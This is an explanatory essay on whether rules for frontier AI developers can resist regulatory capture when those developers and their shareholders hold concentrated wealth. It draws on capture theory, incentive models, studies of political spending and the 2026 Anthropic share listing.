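# Can frontier AI regulation resist capture when developers hold concentrated wealth?

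## What regulatory capture is and how it is told apart from ordinary influence

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence on policymakers leads to policy that works against the public interest. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and broadcasting. Writers on technology policy now apply it to frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train some of the most capable general-purpose AI models yet built. Governments have begun to write rules for these companies, and the question is whether those rules can serve the public when a few of the companies, along with their founders and investors, hold very large fortunes.

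Those rules are recent and patchy. Some are transparency statutes, which require developers to disclose how they manage risk. California enacted one in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them. Several governments also run AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and advise on their risks, usually without power to compel developers. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute, later became CAISI, and was renamed CAISSI in 2026. Governments also have some control over the release of models. US officials exercise it without a licensing statute, which is called de facto licensing. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes the federal approach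 as a pile of workarounds that rely on laws Congress wrote for other purposes and industries. More rules may follow. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported on a new White House taskforce and many competing bills. In November, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI labs, and a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, none of which had been enacted.

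Some of the largest developers have asked for limits, and observers disagree about why. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes two Axios journalists who take the companies' pleas as an admission that they do not trust themselves, or each other, in an open race. The site suggests that the companies may instead want rules that cement their position and block newcomers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American labs were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models eroded their commercial edge. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that "capture" is the wrong word because big business originated the rules and has no need to seize them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks regulation is necessary but would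 not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Accusations of capture can also serve commercial interests. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) question the sincerity of companies and investors who allege capture when the rules would cost them money. They also cite research on Boston, where talk of capture helped legitimise the deregulation of ride-for-hire services. A usable definition must therefore apply the same tests to companies that want rules and companies that oppose them.

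### Outcome and influence

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A bad law that legislators write without any help from industry therefore doesn't qualify, though it is a policy failure. Lobbying that fails, or that wins a change that also benefits the public, counts as influence but not capture.

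Much of this ordinary influence is useful. If an official asks a developer how long a safety test takes and then sets a realistic deadline, industry has shaped the rule and probably improved it. In complex fields, regulators may have no other source for the information they need. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter report a theoretical argument by the political scientist Nolan McCarty that a regulator who depends on companies for specialised information may make decisions that favour them, and that the result may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation at all. An honest regulator doing the best job available may therefore still make decisions that favour industry.

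The public interest is harder to establish. Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave 14 distinct goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but interviewees diverged on the other goals, which included innovation, competitiveness, community empowerment and legal certainty. A light rule may look like sound policy to someone who ranks innovation first and like capture to someone who ranks safety first. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* argues that scholars have failed to find an objective way to identify capture because of this normative element.

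Writing for ProMarket, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter suggests taking the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and, if they were challenged, the courts have upheld. Capture then means that special interests have pulled policy away from the statute's intent. One advantage of this benchmark is that courts already compare agency decisions with legislative intent. But when an agency regulates frontier AI under a law from another era, that law's intent offers little guidance on how to treat a new model. The benchmark also cannot detect influence over the statute itself, which matters while legislatures are still drafting the main laws.

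### Rules that keep rivals out and rules that lose their force

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the idea its most influential form in his 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*. His central thesis was that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures that affect substitute or complementary products, and price-fixing.

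Stigler was most interested in entry control, which protects established firms from new competitors in a way that cash subsidies do not. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler estimated that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every company that then entered refining. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell for decades while freight grew and applicants filed more than 5,000 requests a year. This is entry-barrier capture, in which the burden of rules keeps out competitors of the established firms.

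Stigler had limited evidence for his thesis. He compared the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found looser limits where railway hauls were longer. He attributed this to trucks being less of a threat to railways on long routes. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, relay the competing explanation that sparsely populated states have longer railway hauls and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits. They add that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that events soon fit his account poorly. Within about a decade the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking and adopted environmental rules that industry opposed. A retrospective at ProMarket concedes that Stigler's theory has no role for groups such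 as Greenpeace and the Sierra Club, which helped shape such rules.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that dominant technology companies promote standards that mirror their own internal practices, knowing that rivals with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to comply. His main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot initiative, relying in part on language from lobbyists and industry insiders that softened its requirements. Large firms could absorb the remaining compliance costs more easily than small ones. Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technology to existing general legal principles.

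The privacy act also points to a weakness in that conclusion, because part of what industry obtained was a softer law. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this "corrosive" capture; a plainer name is weakening capture, which leaves rules absent, diluted or unenforced. Their examples come largely from finance. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies issued rulings that preempted, or overrode, state mortgage laws for federally chartered lenders. Banks could also choose the legal form that put them under the least demanding regulator. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is probably now considerably more common than pressure to expand it. If they are right, a lack of AI rules does not show that regulators are free of capture.

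Capture also varies in degree. Moss and Carpenter express this with a simple inequality. Let B be the public benefit of a regulation, K its cost, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit at which the regulation is still worth choosing over the alternative. Capture is strong when

B − K − C < η

and weak otherwise. Take a rule with a benefit of 10, a cost of 4 and a threshold of zero. Capture could destroy up to 6 units of value before the public would do better without the rule. Below that point the sensible response is repair. Even above it, repeal is the wrong remedy for weakening capture, since it would finish the job the industry began; Carpenter and Moss suggest replacing the whole framework in such cases. They suspect that strong capture is rare.

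Political control means that the government of the day steers a regulator for its own ends, whether to reward friends, punish critics or win votes. From outside it can look just like capture, because enforcement slackens and companies gain. Moss and Carpenter cite a study by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer of the US Mine Safety and Health Administration, which found that political appointees measurably affected the regulator's actions, beyond the influence of the mining industry. Political control and capture can also combine, as when a company persuades a president, who then pressures the agency. The distinction matters because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Closer presidential supervision of an agency, for instance, might help against an industry's hold on its staff but would make political control easier.

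### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss think that commentators diagnose capture far too readily, and they propose a "gold standard" for showing it. Anyone who alleges capture should first give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry intentionally pursued this shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that companies had a motive or benefited is not enough, because they can gain from an official's mistake, coincidence, or a rule that also serves the public.

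Two historical cases show how much this standard excludes. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that it would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it is evidence only that one interested observer expected capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers attributed the decision to the quiet influence of established stations. According to Moss and Carpenter, David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. Carpenter and Moss regard the Civil Aeronautics Board as the nearest thing to a proven case, but they consider the third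 requirement unmet even there.

To see how the standard would apply to AI, suppose a legislature orders an agency to make developers submit their most capable models to independent testing before release. The agency's draft rule gives outside testers sixty days with each model. The final rule instead lets developers run the tests themselves and submit a summary. Three large developers had asked for this change, which saves each of them two months and a lot of money.

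None of that establishes capture. The savings show a benefit and the request shows a motive and an action, but officials may have agreed because the argument was good. To meet the first requirement, a critic could start from the statute, which called for independent testing, and add the refutable claim that outside testers catch dangerous faults that developers' own staff miss. If trials showed that both groups found the same faults, the charge would fail. If outsiders found many more, the critic would also meet the second requirement by showing a shift away from the public interest and toward the companies.

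The third requirement calls for evidence from inside the process. It would help to learn that the agency's engineers had advised against the change, that senior officials overruled them after private meetings with the developers, and that the new text followed a company memo almost word for word. Company messages acknowledging that in-house tests missed serious faults would be relevant to intent. The most helpful evidence would be a comparison with a second country that started from the same draft and had the same shortage of qualified testers but no lobbying. If that country had kept the outside tests, the shortage would no longer explain the difference.

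Other findings would be evidence against capture. If university researchers and consumer groups had asked for the same change because they feared long delays, the case would resemble the radio decision of 1927. If the head of government had ordered the change to please voters before an election, political control would be the better diagnosis, unless the developers had secured the order.

The same test applies to companies that ask for stricter rules. Suppose instead that the largest developers successfully lobby for a rule requiring every developer to keep a permanent security team of 200 people, which they already have. Smaller rivals then drop out. This alone doesn't prove entry-barrier capture, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large company's. The critic would have to show that a cheaper requirement would have protected the public equally well, and that the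 large developers pushed for the costlier one to burden their rivals.

Even complete evidence about one rule may not establish capture. Carpenter and Moss define capture as happening consistently or repeatedly, while The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* notes that there is no accepted standard for whether a single weakened rule or skipped inspection is enough.

Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss real cases. Companies seldom record an intention to harm the public, and many of the relevant conversations are private. The standard also covers only some cases of what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which regulators absorb an industry's outlook and sincerely believe that they serve the public by advancing its agenda. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only where companies deliberately set out to shape that outlook for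 private gain. The two-part definition that Wei and colleagues use does not require intent, so it covers more of these cases, though it still requires a causal link. The strict standard suits an accusation against a particular agency or company. Someone designing safeguards can rely on weaker evidence, since it is reasonable to block a likely route of influence before anyone has proved its use.

### Two studies of AI

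Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Each interviewee saw a table of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
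|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Policymakers' deference to status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting means shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Interviewees described companies that warned of losing an AI race with China, or published voluntary safety policies that became the starting point for regulation. Information management mostly means withholding facts about models and how companies build them.

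Most interviewees did not believe US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at that point, though many worried about the level of industry influence. Most feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation to affect competition, and two doubted that it applied. One thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. The other said developers were not yet seeking protection from rivals because they had not turned their products into successful businesses.

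These answers are now dated. When the interviews took place, no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so there was little for anyone to capture. The point about unsuccessful businesses is also out of date, because Hashim and colleagues reported Anthropic's record-breaking stock-market listing in November 2026. The figure of 15 interviews out of 17 measures how widely a small, non-random group of experts recognised a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it changed a law.

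In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances. The most common justification for industry's position, found in 16 of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

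The total of 249 depends heavily on which articles the researchers included, not only on what companies did. They drew 25 articles from a collection of stories about capture that they had shared among themselves. The other 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, found by searching headlines for company names and words such as "antitrust". Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. The revolving door, the movement of people between an industry and its regulators, appeared in 24% and 5%.

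The coding required a lot of judgement too. Two people read each article independently and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, their choices did not overlap at all. They settled the differences by discussion, which is normal for this kind of work, but the low initial agreement suggests that other readers might have reached a different number.

A more basic difficulty is that evidence of a mechanism does not establish that capture occurred. The listed mechanisms include exaggerating what a technology can do, complaining of unfair treatment and disregarding existing law. A company can do all of these without changing any rule, and the coders did not have to show that a policy had changed or that the change had harmed the public. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not seek to quantify how much capture occurs and that their results cannot demonstrate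 cause and effect. They are less careful elsewhere, concluding that their findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and referring in a summary for the general public to "249 cases fitting capture patterns", which a reader could easily take to mean 249 captured decisions.

To measure capture, a researcher would have to start from government decisions rather than news stories. That would mean listing the rules a government made, changed or dropped over some period, including those no newspaper covered, and checking each against the three requirements. Birhane and colleagues offer their list of mechanisms as a source of hypotheses about which kinds of influence affect regulatory outcomes, which is the use their evidence can support.

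## How concentrated wealth changes the incentive to influence a regulator

A company has more reason to influence a rule when a lot of its own money depends on the outcome. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why this favours small groups over large ones, and Stigler built on his argument. When a group wins something from government, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. One member of a small group may still gain enough to justify paying for the whole effort alone, but nobody does in a large group where each person has little at stake.

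A simple condition expresses the incentive. Let Δp be the change that an effort makes to the probability of the preferred outcome, S the stake (what the actor would gain or lose) and c the cost of the effort. Influence pays when

Δp × S > c

Suppose a safety rule would cost one developer $2 billion. Lowering the chance of its adoption by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × $2 billion, so the developer can justify spending up to $20 million. Suppose also that without the rule, 100 million people would each lose $30. Their combined loss of $3 billion is larger than the developer's, but a one-point shift is worth only 30 cents to each of them, too little to justify the time it takes to read the draft rule. If they all gave 30 cents, they would have $30 million and could outspend the developer. But no single contribution would make a noticeable difference, so they do nothing.

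The incentive also depends on how many developers share the cost. If 100 developers shared the $2 billion cost equally, a one-point shift would be worth $200,000 to each. A $10 million campaign would be profitable for the industry as a whole, but no company would gain enough to fund it alone. With four developers, the shift would be worth $5 million to each, and any three could split the campaign's cost and still profit.

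The condition depends on the actor's stake, which is different from the actor's total wealth. A billionaire with no AI holdings has no financial reason to weaken AI rules. Wealth helps pay for influence, and when it consists of shares in a developer, it is also part of the stake. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects AI companies to gain political and economic power and to lobby against restraint, partly because their leaders foresee enormous personal rewards from continued development. That forecast describes capture that weakens rules, but the condition also applies to a developer that asks for a strict rule. S then includes whatever the developer would gain from excluding its rivals.

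### What an official's silence is worth

Olson's argument helps to predict who will try to influence a regulator, but not what it takes to sway an official. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, working paper 1988, journal version 1991) models this with three parties: a firm, the agency that oversees it, and Congress, which sets the terms for both. The firm is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which for certain. Congress pays the firm's costs plus a fee, so it wants to know how cheaply the firm can produce. The agency investigates and sometimes learns the truth, but sometimes learns nothing. It cannot fabricate a finding, but it can hide one by claiming that the search failed.

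An efficient firm benefits when the agency hides the truth. If Congress doesn't know which type it faces, it has to offer terms that an inefficient firm would accept. An efficient firm could take those terms too, meet the cost target with less effort and keep the difference. Congress must leave it at least that well off. If ψ(e) is what effort e costs the firm's managers, and Δβ is the underlying cost gap between the two types, this extra profit is

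Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)

where e is the effort that Congress asks of an inefficient firm. The profit disappears if the agency reports that the firm is efficient, so Φ is the firm's stake in the agency's silence.

The firm can't pass all of this on to the agency, because hidden benefits are expensive to deliver. Laffont and Tirole assume that a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars. The extra cost, λ, reflects the legal risk of a bribe, the fact that officials would prefer cash to entertainment of the same price, and their reluctance to betray the public. The most that the firm can profitably offer is therefore

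stake / (1 + λ)

To keep the agency honest, Congress must make a truthful report worth at least that much more to it than silence.

Suppose an official at an AI testing body has evidence of a dangerous fault in a new model, and disclosing it would cost the developer $2 billion in delays and lost sales. If λ is 9, each dollar of hidden benefit costs the developer ten, but it could still afford to give the official benefits worth $200 million, far more than any public salary. Even if λ were 99, it could afford $20 million.

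Designers of a regulator therefore have to reduce the stake that depends on any one official or raise λ. In the model, Congress reduces the stake by giving an inefficient firm weaker incentives to cut costs. An efficient firm then gains less from concealing its efficiency, but the public bears higher costs and gets less output. An AI regulator could instead have a second team repeat important tests. If the developer cannot influence that team, and the team would find the same fault nine times out of ten, the first official's silence is worth only $200 million to the developer. With λ at 9, the most the developer can offer the official falls to $20 million.

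Criminal penalties, records of meetings and rewards for whistleblowers could raise λ, but job offers are harder to deter. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows that a firm may prefer promising an official a lucrative job to paying a bribe, because hiring former officials publicly demonstrates that it rewards leniency.

Laffont and another economist, David Martimort, later argued that dividing powers between regulators makes secret bargains harder to strike, and that a regulator who holds only part of the information about a firm has less discretion to abuse. Separation offers limited protection when the stakes are this large. If two officials both know of the $2 billion fault and the developer can approach both, the $200 million limit applies to the pair, which still leaves $100 million each. Separation helps more when the developer doesn't know what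 each official has found. Dividing powers also costs more, since each body needs its own qualified staff.

Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress serves the public, which they call "clearly an oversimplification". A rich developer can also lobby legislators, including those who set the agency's budget. In the model, that budget determines how often the agency finds anything.

Nobody in the model pays a bribe, because Congress designs pay and rules to prevent it. The threat of capture still does damage, because Congress adopts weaker incentives to guard against it. A lack of bribery scandals would therefore be weak evidence about how much that threat affects policy.

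### Who holds the wealth

Frontier developers are now worth far more than the $2 billion in these examples. In early November 2026, OpenAI reportedly raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each. The sale eventually raised about $93.5 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*).

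MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports about 13.4 billion shares outstanding. Anthropic was therefore worth roughly $1.2 trillion at the closing price of $88.30 on 20 November, or more if staff options and convertible notes are included. A rule that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost shareholders about $12 billion.

| Holders of Anthropic shares | Approximate value, 19–20 November 2026 |
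|---|---|
| Amazon and Google together | $316 billion |
| Employees | $232 billion to $270 billion |
| Seven founders together | $142 billion |
| Iconiq, an investment firm | more than $26 billion |

The range for employees reflects different sources and share prices. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives $232 billion. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, uses the company's filing to calculate nearly $250 billion at the offer price and more than $270 billion at the first day's close. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Cameron also cites outside estimates that up to 2,800 of them hold more than $10 million and 600 early employees more than $100 million.

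Each Anthropic founder has about $20 billion in shares, or 1.8% of the company. If a rule cost Anthropic $2 billion, each founder's share of the loss would be $36 million, so reducing the chance of the rule by one percentage point would be worth only $360,000 to them. A founder looking only at this return would not spend $20 million of their own money on it, but the company might. Together, the founders own about an eighth of the shares but control 50.1% of the votes, so they have a decisive say over the company, while other shareholders would bear most of the cost of its lobbying.

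Anthropic can easily afford such sums. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had $131 billion on hand before its IPO, although it had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power.

A stock-market listing makes it easier for individuals to turn their shares into cash. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so a founder or engineer can be very rich on paper but have little to spend. Each Anthropic founder sold about $280 million of shares in the flotation. Other directors, staff and former staff could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price, on the first day of trading. Restrictions on selling another 303 million shares end on 15 December, with further releases over the next year. MarketWatch points out that holders may choose not to sell, but those who do will have cash that they can give to a candidate, a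 think tank or a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) without asking the company's board.

Selling also weakens the financial motive. A former employee who has moved all their money into government bonds no longer loses anything when a rule hurts Anthropic. The founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to philanthropy, though the pledges are not legally binding. Fulfilling the pledges would greatly reduce the founders' personal stakes. It might not reduce their control, which Mowshowitz says they hold through a special class of share, and some of the donated money could pay for work on AI policy.

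### Why companies spend so little on politics

Companies spend far less on politics than these incentives would predict. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) revisited it with newer figures. In the 2000 elections, American defence firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, in a year when the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. By one estimate, Congress would have ended a sugar subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years without the industry's $192,000 of contributions in 1985. Those contributions would have paid for themselves even if they had raised the subsidy's chance of surviving by only 0.004 percentage points.

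Companies could legally have given more. Political action committees (PACs), which collect donations from a company's managers or a union's members, could give $10,000 to a candidate over two years. Only 4% of their contributions to congressional candidates came near that limit, and 40% of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC.

Ansolabehere and colleagues think companies donate little because they get little in return. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress and found that about three quarters of the estimates showed either no significant effect of contributions or an effect in the opposite direction to the one expected. They also analysed how often members of the House of Representatives voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points on a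 100-point scale, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed the score by more than 30 points. When they compared each member's votes over time, which removes the effect of lasting personal views, the association with contributions disappeared.

"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" concludes that most political giving resembles giving to charity. About 21 million Americans contributed to the 2000 elections, giving an average of $115 each. Politicians who can raise money from so many people have little need to please any one company.

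On this account, a donation's Δp is so close to zero that even a huge stake doesn't justify much spending. But roll-call votes are public and depend heavily on party, so a company may get more from changing a definition in a bill or persuading an agency to accept a weaker test. Few voters would notice either. The evidence on agencies is thinner, though Ansolabehere and colleagues cite one study of American trade duties which found that an industry's contributions typically made no difference to the agency's decisions.

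Interest groups also spent about $3 billion on lobbying in 1997 and 1998, ten times what they donated through PACs. Counting this spending narrows the gap but leaves much of it unexplained, and Ansolabehere and colleagues found surprisingly little evidence that lobbying changes policy.

The paper also mentions another possible explanation for low political spending, Olson's free-rider problem. When a favourable rule benefits a whole industry, each company would rather let the others pay to secure it. If political money has little effect, larger fortunes in fewer hands may not change much. But if free riding held spending down, a handful of AI developers that each receive a large share of the benefit should spend much more.

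The 2003 analysis cannot settle this for AI because it describes a system in which small donors supplied most of the money and individuals rarely used their right to spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. A founder who spent $100 million on a few races would be far outside the range of its data. Officials may also give way before a trillion-dollar company spends anything, because they expect it to sue them or fund their opponents, and this influence would not appear in spending totals.

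### When rich rivals restrain each other

Frontier developers compete with one another, so one company's money may offset another's. This is most likely when a rule would move business between them. If a testing requirement would cost one developer $2 billion and bring its rival $1.5 billion in new sales, the rival has reason to support the requirement and expose faults the first developer would like to hide. An official tempted to stay silent about those faults then faces a well-funded opponent who may reveal them anyway. Laffont and Tirole's companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1988), considers a similar check in which advocacy groups use regulatory hearings to challenge a proposed rule. A rival can act as a check only if it has its own evidence, which it may lack if only the regulator and the developer see the test results.

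Rivalry gives much less protection when developers want the same thing. In the original model, Laffont and Tirole add a group of environmentalists who want the firm to produce less because production causes pollution. The firm wants the agency to hide information because this protects the firm's extra profit. The environmentalists also want it hidden, because Congress allows less production when it knows less, so the two groups' pressures add up. The same could happen if every leading model had the same dangerous fault. Each developer would gain if the official kept quiet about it, and the official could expect favours from all of them.

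Shared ownership can weaken rivalry further. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns a large part of it, so a rule that hurts Anthropic reduces the value of Google's investment even when the rule sends customers to Google's models.

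## Whether the wealthy get the policies they prefer

If wealth buys influence, government decisions should follow the preferences of the rich more closely than those of everyone else. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known test of this. It concluded that affluent citizens and business groups had a substantial influence on federal policy, while average citizens had little or none. Researchers have since argued about whether the data can support that conclusion.

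### How Gilens and Page measured influence

Gilens and his assistants collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. They then searched news reports, government data and academic papers to see whether each change happened within four years. Because the surveys used different income brackets, Gilens estimated the share of people who favoured each change at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. The 50th percentile represented the average citizen and the 90th represented "economic elites".

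For interest groups, the researchers used lobbies that *Fortune* magazine had ranked among the most powerful, plus ten industries with high lobbying expenditures. They recorded which groups took a side on each proposal and how strongly, and combined the positions into one score:

alignment = ln(F + 0.5f + 1) − ln(O + 0.5o + 1)

F is the number of groups strongly in favour and f the number somewhat in favour, while O and o are the corresponding numbers opposed. The logarithms make each additional group count for less. If nobody is opposed, a second strong supporter raises the score by about 0.41 and an eleventh by about 0.09.

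Gilens and Page then ran a regression, which estimates how a policy's chance of adoption changes with one factor while the others stay fixed. They scaled all three factors from 0 to 1.

| Whose position | Estimated effect when considered alone | Estimated effect with the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

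Average citizens' preferences have almost no apparent effect on policy after controlling for those of the affluent, though they seem influential when considered alone. Gilens and Page infer that average citizens often got what they wanted, but mainly because affluent people wanted it too. With the other factors held at neutral, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens supported it. Its chance rose from 18% when one in five affluent people supported it to 45% when four in five did.

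Business groups as a whole had nearly twice the estimated effect of mass-membership groups such as unions. The average business group was no more influential than the average membership group, but about twice as many business groups were active on each issue. Business groups' positions were also unrelated to the preferences of affluent individuals. Affluent people tended to want less government spending on almost everything, while defence contractors and drug companies lobbied for more in their own fields. A developer and its wealthy shareholders may likewise want different things from government.

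The three factors together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page think this is partly because their measures are rough, but they also allow that policymaking may be too idiosyncratic for any general model. In either case, their results are a poor guide to whether any single bill will pass.

### How often the rich and the middle disagree

*When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) re-examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of the affluent and of middle-income people agreed on 1,594 of them, or nearly 90%, and disagreed on only 185. When the two groups agreed, the outcome can't show which one the government was following.

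| | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent majority in favour, middle-income majority against | 40 | 67 |
| Middle-income majority in favour, affluent majority against | 20 | 58 |

The affluent got their way in 98 cases (53%), a share not significantly different from half. In 40 of these, the government adopted a proposal they favoured, and in the other 58 it did not adopt one they opposed. Branham and colleagues conclude that the affluent do slightly better but do not dominate.

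The right baseline for the affluent's share of wins is slightly below half. Most proposals fail, so the side that opposes change has an advantage, and here the middle-income majority was more often the opponent. If the government had adopted proposals at the same overall rate of 32% whichever majority favoured them, the affluent would have won about 47% of the time. Adoption rates give a clearer comparison. The government adopted 37% of the proposals that only the affluent majority favoured and 26% of those that only the middle-income majority favoured, a difference that Branham and colleagues report as just statistically significant.

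The poor did worse. When most poor and middle-income people wanted a change and most affluent people did not, the government adopted it 20% of the time. It adopted 24% of the proposals that all three groups opposed. The 20% figure comes from only 54 proposals, so the difference between the two means little, but the combined support of the poor and middle-income groups clearly did little to overcome affluent opposition.

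Bashir (2015) also found the 53% figure, but argued that the original regression underestimates the influence of people on median incomes. In his simulations, a regression on such similar preferences could easily produce a near-zero effect by mistake. Gilens replied that correlation between two factors makes estimates less precise but does not bias them, and that the margins of error were small compared with the gap between 0.03 and 0.76. He also found that Bashir had kept only about 5% of the simulated datasets, and that these were unrepresentative. When Gilens removed this restriction and corrected another step, fewer than 1% of the datasets gave a near-zero effect.

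That answers Bashir's simulation, but the regression has another weakness. Survey errors for different income groups tend to run in the same direction, which makes the groups' views look more alike than they are. Gilens and Page corrected for this, lowering the correlation between middle-income and affluent preferences from 0.94 to 0.78. Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University, found that their results depend heavily on the size of this correction. He judges it almost certainly too large in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* (2026).

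### Getting what you want without having influence

Enns's earlier paper, *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), offered a reason why middle-income voters don't revolt. Two groups can support a policy to different degrees and still rank policies in the same order. Suppose 72% of middle-income people and 60% of the affluent want more money for schools, while 52% and 40% want a higher minimum wage. A politician who listened only to the affluent would still put schools first, as the middle-income group wants. Enns calls this coincidental representation.

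In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015), Gilens accepts that preferences overlap but denies that this makes up for a lack of influence. He distinguishes a group's influence over policy from the match between its preferences and what government does. He also calculated that, on a subset of issues, the affluent were twice as likely to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), replied that this subset was 5.1% of the data, and that giving middle-income people the same success rate on those issues would have changed only about 20 outcomes over more than two decades.

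Both points can be true, but Gilens's distinction matters more for regulation. People who get what they want only because the powerful agree with them have no protection when that agreement ends, and it might end over a rule that would cost developers billions of dollars. Enns's count is a reason not to assume that such conflicts are common across government.

### A problem with studying only the disagreements

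Gilens had also tried to separate the groups' influence by looking only at proposals on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Many researchers copied this method because it seems to isolate the cases that matter. Enns's 2026 article shows that the method can make a group with influence appear to have none.

Consider four invented proposals:

| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
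|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 40% |

From A to B, and again from C to D, support among the poor rises by 20 points and the chance of adoption rises by 10. But a straight line fitted through all four proposals is flat, so a researcher who pooled them would conclude that the views of the poor made no difference. Among the affluent, the pooled chance of adoption still rises by 10 points as support goes from 40% to 60%. The poor seem to lose their influence because A and B, which the affluent like more than the poor do, have a better chance to begin with. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data.

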